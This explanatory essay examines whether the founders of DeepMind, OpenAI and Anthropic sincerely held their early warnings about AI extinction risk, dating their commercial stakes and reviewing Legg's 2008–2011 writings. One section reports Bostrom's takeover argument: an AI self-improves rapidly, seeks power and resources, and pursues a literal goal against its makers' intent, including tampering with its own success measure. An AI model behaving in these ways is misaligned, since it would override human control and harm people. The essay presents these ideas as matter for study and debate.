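# What the founders of AI laboratories wrote about catastrophic risk before commercial success

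## The founders, their laboratories and the question about their motives

DeepMind (now owned by Google), OpenAI and Anthropic have done much of the work behind today's most capable artificial intelligence. Founders of these companies have said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and several were saying much the same years before they had much to sell. Many listeners doubt their sincerity, because an executive who says the product could kill everyone but keeps building it seems either not to believe the warning or to have some use for it. Much of the argument about the founders' honesty now depends on their early statements.

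The warnings concern catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Job losses, fake images and biased software are narrower harms, and a person can worry a great deal about them while thinking it absurd that AI could cause extinction.

### Five founders and three companies

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Legg, a New Zealander, was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book of forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took the prospect of human-level machines seriously enough to start a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, and he titled his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Suleyman, a political activist, was a childhood friend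 of Hassabis. The three set out to build a machine with general intelligence and then use it to solve humanity's other problems. Google bought the company in 2014.

All three still work in the industry. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. He then became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, and in November 2026 he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. In *Really, really nervous*, Abhijith M B (2026) contrasted that remark with Microsoft's continuing effort to put AI agents into Windows, a small example of the common complaint that founders warn about AI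 while continuing to build it.

Sam Altman grew up in St Louis, dropped out of Stanford and, before he was thirty, became president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. OpenAI grew out of a dinner in August 2015. Greg Brockman, who was there and became a co-founder, recalls that the other guests brought ideas, but Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk already had a clear picture of a project to build safe AI for everyone's benefit. They launched OpenAI that December as a nonprofit, and Altman is its chief executive.

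Dario Amodei came to AI from biophysics. He earned a doctorate at Princeton with a thesis on neural circuits, then worked at Stanford's medical school, the Chinese company Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI. In January 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, which he leads. Unlike the other founders, he was an employee when he wrote his early work on catastrophic risk.

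### General intelligence and the case for catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work a human can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and he and his former employer Ben Goertzel made it popular. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

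The best-known argument that such a mind would be dangerous comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The argument has roughly four steps.

1. Once machines reach human level they may pass it quickly, because designing better AI is itself intellectual work that a machine could then do.
2. A system far ahead of every rival might gain enough power to shape the future as it liked.
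3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, and a goal such as computing the digits of pi is a great deal easier to write down than human welfare.
4. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. Human beings are possible threats, and they also occupy and consist of useful matter.

Together, these steps make extinction a side effect. In Bostrom's standard example, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The AI has no ill will toward anyone. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) stresses that it has not misunderstood its makers either. It may know exactly what they wanted, but it pursues the goal they actually gave it.

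The speed of the first step matters a good deal, since a slow transition would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example of a fast one. Suppose an AI makes its first breakthrough in AI design after nine days, and each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by a tenth. The waits are then 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.29 days and so on, and their sum never exceeds 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days. In theory, the AI makes an unlimited number of breakthroughs within that time. This result depends on the assumption that the gain stays at a tenth. If each breakthrough were harder to find than the last, progress could just as well slow to a stop.

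GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, listed other weaknesses in the argument while looking into whether philanthropists should fund work on the problem. The argument depends on a system that acts on the world in pursuit of a goal, and people might build powerful tools that only answer questions long before they build such an agent. A system with a bad goal might tamper with its own measure of success and do nothing worse. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of a good tournament player to beating everyone. GiveWell called the argument "highly speculative" but still thought it plausible enough to prepare for. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, was among those who thought it hardly worth the time, and he compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

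A founder could have sincerely accepted this argument and still been wrong. The dispute over motives is only about whether the founders were sincere, but people on both sides tend to confuse that with whether they were right.

### A very small field

The founders got the argument from other people. Before Bostrom's book, the main organization working on it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit built around the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006, and Legg and Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. Katja Grace, a researcher who went to stay with the people around the institute in 2009, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that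 about twenty of them lived locally and many more commented on blogs.

Altman and Amodei had contact with the same circle. Amodei took part in a recorded conversation about MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the first of two blog posts on the danger of machine intelligence in early 2015. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, say that they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed and told them that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. Both recollections appear in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

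GiveWell's review, published in August 2015, shows how little money was involved. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Three newer organizations, at Cambridge, Stanford and Boston, had no figures to report, and the one in Boston, the Future of Life Institute, described itself as run by volunteers. Musk had just given that institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, more than four times those two figures combined. It received over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. So academics were willing to work on the subject when funding was available, but hardly anyone had offered it before 2015.

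The same few names recur in these documents. Amodei was a scientific adviser to GiveWell on this review. Altman thanked him for reading drafts of the two posts, along with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and was a GiveWell analyst by August. Because the five founders had read the same book and, in some cases, one another's drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence of the danger than five independent judgments would be, though what each wrote can still be evidence of what he believed.

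Some early signatures are also weak evidence that the signer worried about catastrophe. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all signed an open letter in January 2015 that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". So did Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became one of the most outspoken people accusing the industry of spreading fear. GiveWell said it could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse the worry about losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many items in a research agenda linked to the letter.

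### The dispute since 2023

Few people outside this circle cared what its members believed until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The companies then began to ask for oversight. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that laboratories like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. AI Impacts (2023), a research group Grace co-founded, later collected this passage with similar ones. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate hearing that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical"; the psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, quotes the words in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). Two weeks later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as heads of their companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk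 of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

Critics replied quickly and often scornfully. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and argued that it drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared it to the bluff of a man in a bar who shouts for his friends to hold him back. On this view, warning that a product could end the world is a way of boasting about how powerful it is.

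Investors made a different charge, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. An established company can afford audits and licences that would put a small rival out of business, so it may gain from rules that look like a burden. Fortune (2023) reported this complaint from the venture capitalists Bill Gurley and Marc Andreessen, who made their living from start-ups and so had their own interest in light rules. There was some evidence for their complaint. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had defended the company's decision to stop publishing its models partly on grounds of safety, but conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Altman, however, told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source work.

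Defenders of the founders pointed to how early the concerns about AI had been raised. On 28 April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, Olivia Jimenez reposted Altman's two essays of 2015 on LessWrong, a forum where people had been discussing AI risk for over a decade. Jimenez (2023), in *[Linkpost] Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, was surprised that so few people had read them and pointed out that they came before OpenAI. A reader commented that the posts were an honest guide to Altman's views because at that time he had no financial or reputational stake in the development of AGI. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In testimony that openparliament.ca reproduces, he called the idea that the concerns were a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" because they went back decades, but he allowed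 that the executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 that if talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies should talk about it too, but most of them do the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. This is a fair argument against the idea of an industry-wide plot. It is a weaker argument against the suspicion that a young laboratory once found such talk useful in a way that Meta never would, because the laboratory had to attract researchers and money to an improbable goal.

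Some critics accept that the fear was real and hold it against the founders. Salon (2024) argued that the people who preached doom had done more to speed up AGI than its open enthusiasts, by spreading the idea and going to work for the companies. A reader of Grace's history granted that the executives obviously had not invented AI risk to promote their companies, but could not rule out that they were *using* it for that purpose.

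The dispute over the founders' motives has grown as the sums of money have grown. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety teams, backed him in a post and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Anthropic was then weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

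One defence of the founders' motives cites old posts and interviews in which several of them voiced concern about catastrophic risk before they had a commercial stake, meaning anything of monetary value they could expect to gain from being believed. According to this argument, the stake cannot have produced the concern because it did not yet exist.

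## What counts as a commercial stake, and when each founder had one

A founder's commercial stake is harder to date than a warning. Posts and interviews carry dates, but founders receive money in several forms, some of them years before the laboratory has anything to sell.

### Kinds of stake

The most obvious commercial stake is equity, a share in the ownership of a company. Equity can be very valuable before the company has any customers, because its price depends on what buyers expect the company to become. A salary is usually a weaker stake. Speaking in public may help an employee get a better job or cause them to lose their current one, but few employers pay people to say that the product is dangerous.

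Some commercial stakes are temporary. A founder who is raising money, hiring staff or negotiating a sale has a reason to care what certain investors, recruits or buyers think at the time. Someone planning a company also has a stake before the company exists. They own no shares in it and no register records their interest, so outsiders tend to learn of it only if a court case makes their letters public.

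In every case the gain has to come from being believed, which makes the founders' warnings hard to classify. Anyone who says that AGI might kill us all is also saying that AGI is possible. Investors back a laboratory because they believe it is possible, and a warning may strengthen that belief even in someone who isn't worried about the danger. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, seems to have been unworried. He told the Singularity Summit in 2009 that he feared a robot uprising less than a long wait for the Singularity, as Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google*. Talk of extinction probably did little to help Hassabis persuade Thiel. It may have appealed more to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk, and whose fund ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind.

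Status in a community, influence over governments and a place in history are not commercial stakes, though they can motivate a person just as strongly. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that when an interviewer asked Altman in September 2026 whether he did his job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true" and talked about having the most impactful job in the world and leaving a mark. Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing separates control from money. A single special share will give a company run by the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The argument from timing cannot rule out motives like these, because Legg, for example, could earn the respect of people who worried about AI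 as easily in 2008, when he had no company, as in 2011, when he did.

### DeepMind from the first pitch to the sale

Hassabis was planning a company well before DeepMind existed. He spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit of August 2010, and in Hodson's account his lecture there was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. His opening slide already carried the DeepMind logo. He formally founded the company on 15 November and raised £2 million, of which Thiel supplied £1.4 million. Business Insider gives Thiel's investment as about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. So anything Hassabis said in public about AGI from the second half of 2009 onwards may have had an investor in view. Legg met him only in 2009, so DeepMind cannot have influenced what Legg wrote before then.

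Money became tight at DeepMind. By late 2012 Thiel thought the company too expensive to back again, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, and turned down a higher offer from Facebook. Google completed the purchase in January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, and most later accounts use $600 million. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board while they were negotiating the sale.

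The British company register shows roughly what each DeepMind founder stood to receive from the sale. Of about 16.4 million shares at the time, Thiel's Founders Fund held 27 per cent, Hassabis 21 per cent, Suleyman 5.3 per cent and Legg 4.5 per cent, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. At a price of $600 million, Hassabis's shares were worth about $126 million, Suleyman's $32 million and Legg's $27 million, before counting any share options. The founders still had a stake five years later, because they had not yet reached the date on which they could leave and keep their payout. Alphabet had reportedly pushed that date back by two years.

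DeepMind's founders became rich before the company was close to making a profit. It had sold almost nothing by then. Even in 2017, its income included £54 million billed to other Alphabet companies, and it lost £282 million.

### Altman and a laboratory without owners

When Altman published his two posts in early 2015, he was running Y Combinator, which takes shares in the start-ups it coaches. He therefore had an interest in young technology companies doing well, but it is hard to see how a warning about machine intelligence would have raised the value of those shares. The earliest trace of OpenAI in the emails released through Musk's later lawsuit is a message from 25 May 2015, three months after the first post, in which Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

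By 24 June Altman had a plan to pay researchers a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", as he wrote in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He evidently thought that owning a piece of the technology might distort a researcher's judgment. In November Musk objected that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) later released. They went ahead with the nonprofit and announced it on 11 December.

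A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could own part of OpenAI, but it still needed donors. Musk pressed the others to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails. Musk's donations came to roughly $38 million. If Altman's 2026 testimony is accurate, the early years cost him money. He said he had put in $3.75 million at the start and had then given early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that", as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

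OpenAI also needed staff, and its public message had financial value in recruiting them. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. It added $100,000 the day after the launch, after Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counter-offers. One recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever said in court he had declined $6 million a year at Google. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and in the draft announcement OpenAI admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more. If a mission persuades someone to give up a million dollars a year, it saves the employer about that much. Safety was only part of OpenAI's mission, but Altman had a practical reason to talk about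 it from the summer of 2015.

OpenAI changed its legal form after its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit, whose investors could earn returns only up to a fixed limit. Microsoft had discussed selling the nonprofit $60 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, and it invested in the new company in 2019. It also helped to fund the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake when OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

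Altman received no equity in that restructuring. A year earlier, he had denied press reports that he was about to get a very large holding, and OpenAI's chair told reporters that the board had discussed equity for him but had not decided anything, according to Fortune (2024). He has an indirect interest through an old Y Combinator investment, which he calls "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". He now regrets not taking the stock and says that having none destroyed trust. His co-founders Sutskever and Brockman did take equity. Sutskever values his stake at about $7 billion, and Brockman faced questions in court about one worth $30 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026).

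A stake is what a person could expect to gain at the time, so those later sums don't show what the founders had at stake in 2015. Their expectations seem to have been modest. According to ABC7 News, Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google looked too far ahead. He was defending himself against the charge that he had enriched himself from a charity, so his testimony alone is weak evidence, but the old emails support it. On launch day, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

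### Amodei's years as an employee

Amodei worked in AI as an employee for a little over six years before he founded a company. He left Stanford for Baidu in 2014, then moved to Google, and joined OpenAI in 2016. At Google he probably had stock as well as a salary. Brockman noted in early 2016 that one leading Google researcher was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. But one employee's safety paper was not going to move Google's share price. He had a more realistic stake in his next job, since OpenAI was hiring and Altman had wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" there.

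Amodei became a founder with equity in January 2021. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, he owned about 240 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, those shares were worth $14.2 billion at the last private price and would be worth about twice that at the $2 trillion valuation the press has reported. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

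| Date | Event | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Legg studies and works as an academic | Academic income only |
| 2009 to August 2010 | Hassabis prepares his approach to Thiel | A planned company, then money being raised |
| November 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind | Equity, salary, investors and recruits |
| 2013 | Hassabis negotiates with Google | A sale |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for about $600 million | Payout for the founders, part of it tied to staying |
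| Early 2015 | Altman publishes his two posts | Y Combinator salary and shares; none in OpenAI |
| May 2015 | Altman proposes a laboratory to Musk | A planned organisation |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit | Donors and recruits |
| 2016 | Amodei moves from Google to OpenAI | Salary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company; Microsoft invests later that year | Outside investment; no direct equity for Altman |
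| January 2021 | Amodei and others found Anthropic | Equity, salary, investors and recruits |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Commercial success begins for OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | 27 per cent for Microsoft, none for Altman |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files for a stock market listing | Amodei's shares worth about $14 billion |

### Before success and before any stake

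People who defend the founders by pointing to dates sometimes mean that they spoke before their companies had succeeded, and sometimes that they spoke before they had anything to gain. If commercial success means large income from outside customers, it came late to all three laboratories. Almost everything in the early record precedes it, including Legg's 2011 interview, the 2014 ethics board, Altman's 2015 posts and interviews, and Amodei's 2016 safety paper. But this test is lenient, because even a statement DeepMind's founders made on the day they sold their company for $600 million would count as coming before commercial success.

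If a founder must have had no commercial stake at all, much less material qualifies. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis does, unless one counts a $10,000 prize in the name of the Singularity Institute. His 2011 interview does not, because by then he owned part of a start-up that was hiring and would soon need more money. Legg has said that he often raised the risks of AGI with job applicants, and that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", according to TIME. He wanted to see who could be comfortable with ideas that far ahead of the technology. How badly the interview fails the test is therefore debatable, since talking about risk probably put off some recruits as well as helping him pick out others. Very little from Hassabis qualifies, since he was already working towards a meeting with an investor in 2009.

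Altman published his posts about nine months before OpenAI was announced, when he had no equity in it, no salary from it and no donors to please. They belong with the statements made under a stake only if he was already planning a laboratory when he wrote them, for example by courting Musk. His email of 25 May reads as if he was trying out an idea, which suggests that he had no settled plan in February, but he opens it by saying that he had been thinking about the subject a lot.

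Amodei clearly had no commercial stake in his recorded 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, because he was a university researcher with no laboratory to promote. His 2016 paper was written without a commercial stake only if an ordinary salary, some Google stock and the prospect of a job at OpenAI are too small to count. They were small compared with a founder's shares, and warning about AI was not obviously the best way to increase any of them.

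## What Legg and Hassabis said about AI risk from 2008 to 2016

Legg wrote about the dangers of advanced AI for years before he co-founded DeepMind, usually for small audiences that already took the idea seriously. Hassabis left almost no writing on the subject from those years. When reporters began asking him about the dangers after Google bought DeepMind, he was much calmer than Legg had been.

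### Legg's thesis

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to act as well as any general agent could in a very wide range of environments, but needs unlimited computing power. Legg used AIXI to define and measure intelligence, and proved some limits on what similar agents could do on real computers. He discussed the consequences for humanity in the last chapter, which is thirteen pages long. In the abstract he said only that he would consider whether the topic "deserves greater study".

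Legg began that chapter by arguing that machines more intelligent than people are possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a supercomputer of the time could fill a large hall and use 10 megawatts. He then roughly estimated how much computing a brain does. The human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the cells can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 performed 10¹⁵, and Legg expected machines ten times faster within a few years. If his estimate was a hundred times too low, he thought, the hardware would take another ten years. He admitted that nobody would know the true figure until a simulated brain worked.

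Legg then turned to the danger. He expected that once someone had demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a larger and more powerful one would soon follow. It could start the runaway improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The outcome might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg gave no probability for either, and he did not mention extinction. He based his case for action on only two premises, that the impact would be profound and that there was at least a small chance of it in the foreseeable future. Because people are slow to settle moral questions, he concluded: "We need to be seriously working on these things now."

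Legg hedged everything in the chapter except that call to prepare. His readers were examiners and other AI researchers, among whom, he wrote, the topic was "almost taboo", so a young academic had little to gain from raising it. He did have sympathisers at the Singularity Institute, which he described as perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, and he later won a prize in its name. But he also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal, which someone seeking the institute's favour would probably have left out.

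In the last paragraph of his thesis, Legg quoted Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of power and wrote that if anything ever approached absolute power, a super intelligent machine would come close. He thought Acton was perhaps too pessimistic. In Legg's view, power amplifies intentions, good or bad, and careful preparation might bring about an age of prosperity as well as avert a disaster. *Superintelligence FAQ* leaves out the "if" and attributes the remark to interviews, in which it says Legg stated his belief that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power".

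### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out "Friendly AI" before anyone built AGI. He meant AI whose design ensures that it stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. Legg shared his worry but thought the plan would fail, and Legg's reasons for doubting it are also reasons for starting a company like DeepMind.

Legg's doubts went back to about 2006. According to a 2016 blog post, *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, he believed then that he had the sketch of a proof that nobody could ever prove an AI friendly, but the sketch turned out not to be solid. In one reader's reconstruction of the idea, proving that an AI is both powerful and safe requires first proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for very powerful algorithms. Legg did prove something similar in his thesis, that very powerful prediction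 algorithms exist but are necessarily complex and cannot be discovered by mathematical analysis. The reader also noticed a gap in the argument, because someone might still prove that *if* a certain AI is powerful, then it is safe, without proving that it is powerful.

In 2008 Legg raised his objections with Yudkowsky in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The post described how Yudkowsky had looked back in 2002 at his early plans for AI and realized he was not ready to build anything. Legg argued against waiting for a solution to friendliness before building AGI. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer to find than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on having the solution first would lose to one that didn't.

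Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky complained that people who wanted to build AGI kept warning that somebody else would build it first, while ignoring basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers". Legg did not dispute that the stakes were that high. He wrote that if somebody was going to switch on a super intelligent machine, he would rather have one "that will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He said his whole position was that the first powerful AGI should be made as safe as possible, since it was likely to be the one that mattered.

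These comments are better evidence of what Legg believed than the thesis is, because they are blunter and he made them in a long argument among strangers, when he had no company. They also give a worried person a reason to join the race, and critics of the founders have often found that reasoning suspiciously convenient. Even in 2008, it may have suited what Legg wanted to do. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked him what he would love to accomplish before he died, and he answered that he would like to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place. He also said that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so tricky. The interview has no date, but it must come from 2008 or 2009, because Legg refers to his finished thesis and places the middle of the 2010s in "the next decade".

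Legg proposed the same strategy in a 2009 blog post on how to fund safe AGI. He thought the Singularity Institute was betting everything on a single, heavily constrained approach. He suggested something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. When one team began making serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. Of everything he wrote before DeepMind, this comes closest to a pitch, since he was a plausible member of such a team, but he could have left out the safety half if he had only wanted to attract investors.

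### The Halloween talk

On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke for about two hours at Birkbeck College in London to 50 members and guests of UKH+, a group interested in using technology to transcend human limits. The announcement of the talk, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Upcoming, 2009), listed "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" as the last topic. Wood (2009) wrote up the event two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* and reproduced the argument of the final slide.

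Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks (a kind of many-layered neural network), and they would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He had asked people in the field whether they would understand the brain's reward learning system before 2020, and they typically said well before then. From this he concluded that many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and be allowed to use supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. The slide ended by identifying the problem that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

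This is more definite than the thesis because it gives a date, a sequence of events and a missing safeguard, though it still gives no probability that things would go badly. It was Wood who called it a nightmare and added that the results might be completely unpredictable. He saw two responses and liked neither. Moving effort from AGI to Friendly AI looked very hard because people all over the world were working independently, and counting on AGI to arrive late seemed reckless. A commenter suspected that nobody could create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late.

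It is harder to tell whether Legg had a commercial stake when he gave the talk than when he wrote the thesis, because he met Hassabis in the year of the talk. If the two had begun to discuss a company by Halloween, Legg had some incentive to persuade people that AGI was close, but less incentive to tell them that nobody would know how to control it.

### The 2011 interview, answer by answer

Legg's most quoted early statement is a 2011 interview, given when DeepMind was less than a year old and he owned part of it. It belongs to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, for which Alexander Kruel emailed a set of questions to academics between 2011 and 2013 and posted their replies on LessWrong. Kruel introduced Legg as a researcher who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of intelligence. Neither Kruel's introduction nor Legg's answers mentioned DeepMind, so readers could not take his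 stake into account. The omission also suggests that he did not mean the interview as publicity for the company.

Kruel first asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. He told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on 2028 more than twenty years earlier, while he was a software engineer. In a blog post from the end of 2011, he said he was "once again" leaving his forecast unchanged, which partly supports this recollection.

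The figures are rough. In the blog post he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. If the curve starts in 2011, it gives a 10 per cent chance by about 2021, 50 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The 50 per cent date nearly matches the one he gave Kruel, but the 90 per cent date is fourteen years earlier. He was evidently confident about the late 2020s and had not thought very hard about the tails.

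The second question was how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg said it depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between that happening within a year of something like human-level AI and within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His range applies only to badly done AI. Kruel had also asked about outcomes in which humans suffer. Legg thought that a machine that decided to get rid of humans would do it "pretty efficiently", and that prolonged suffering was quite unlikely.

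When asked how fast a human-level machine might improve itself, Legg was less sure of an intelligence explosion than his thesis suggests. He expected the human team that understood the machine to scale it up before it began to improve itself. After that, he thought progress could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even the best possible algorithms might gain little from extra computing power.

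Kruel then asked whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that without a concrete understanding of AGI the analysis would be "very shaky". This view suited someone who had just founded a company to build AGI, but Legg had told Yudkowsky the same thing in 2008, before he founded it. One LessWrong reader objected that understanding AGI doesn't require trying to build one, since researchers could map out a range of designs, check that the range was safe and only then explore it.

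Legg said that reducing the risks needed much more money than it was getting, but he doubted that more would help and thought it might even make things worse. He thought the larger obstacle was cultural, and expected the study of AI risk to stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

Kruel asked Legg to rank the risk from AI on the assumption that nobody did anything to reduce it. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought awareness of the problem was too low, but worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

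The last question was what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind was then working in much the same direction, and its first famous result, in 2013, was a program that learned several Atari video games from screen images. This answer served the company better than his others because it made DeepMind's own research programme the sign to watch for, although readers in 2011 could not have known of the connection.

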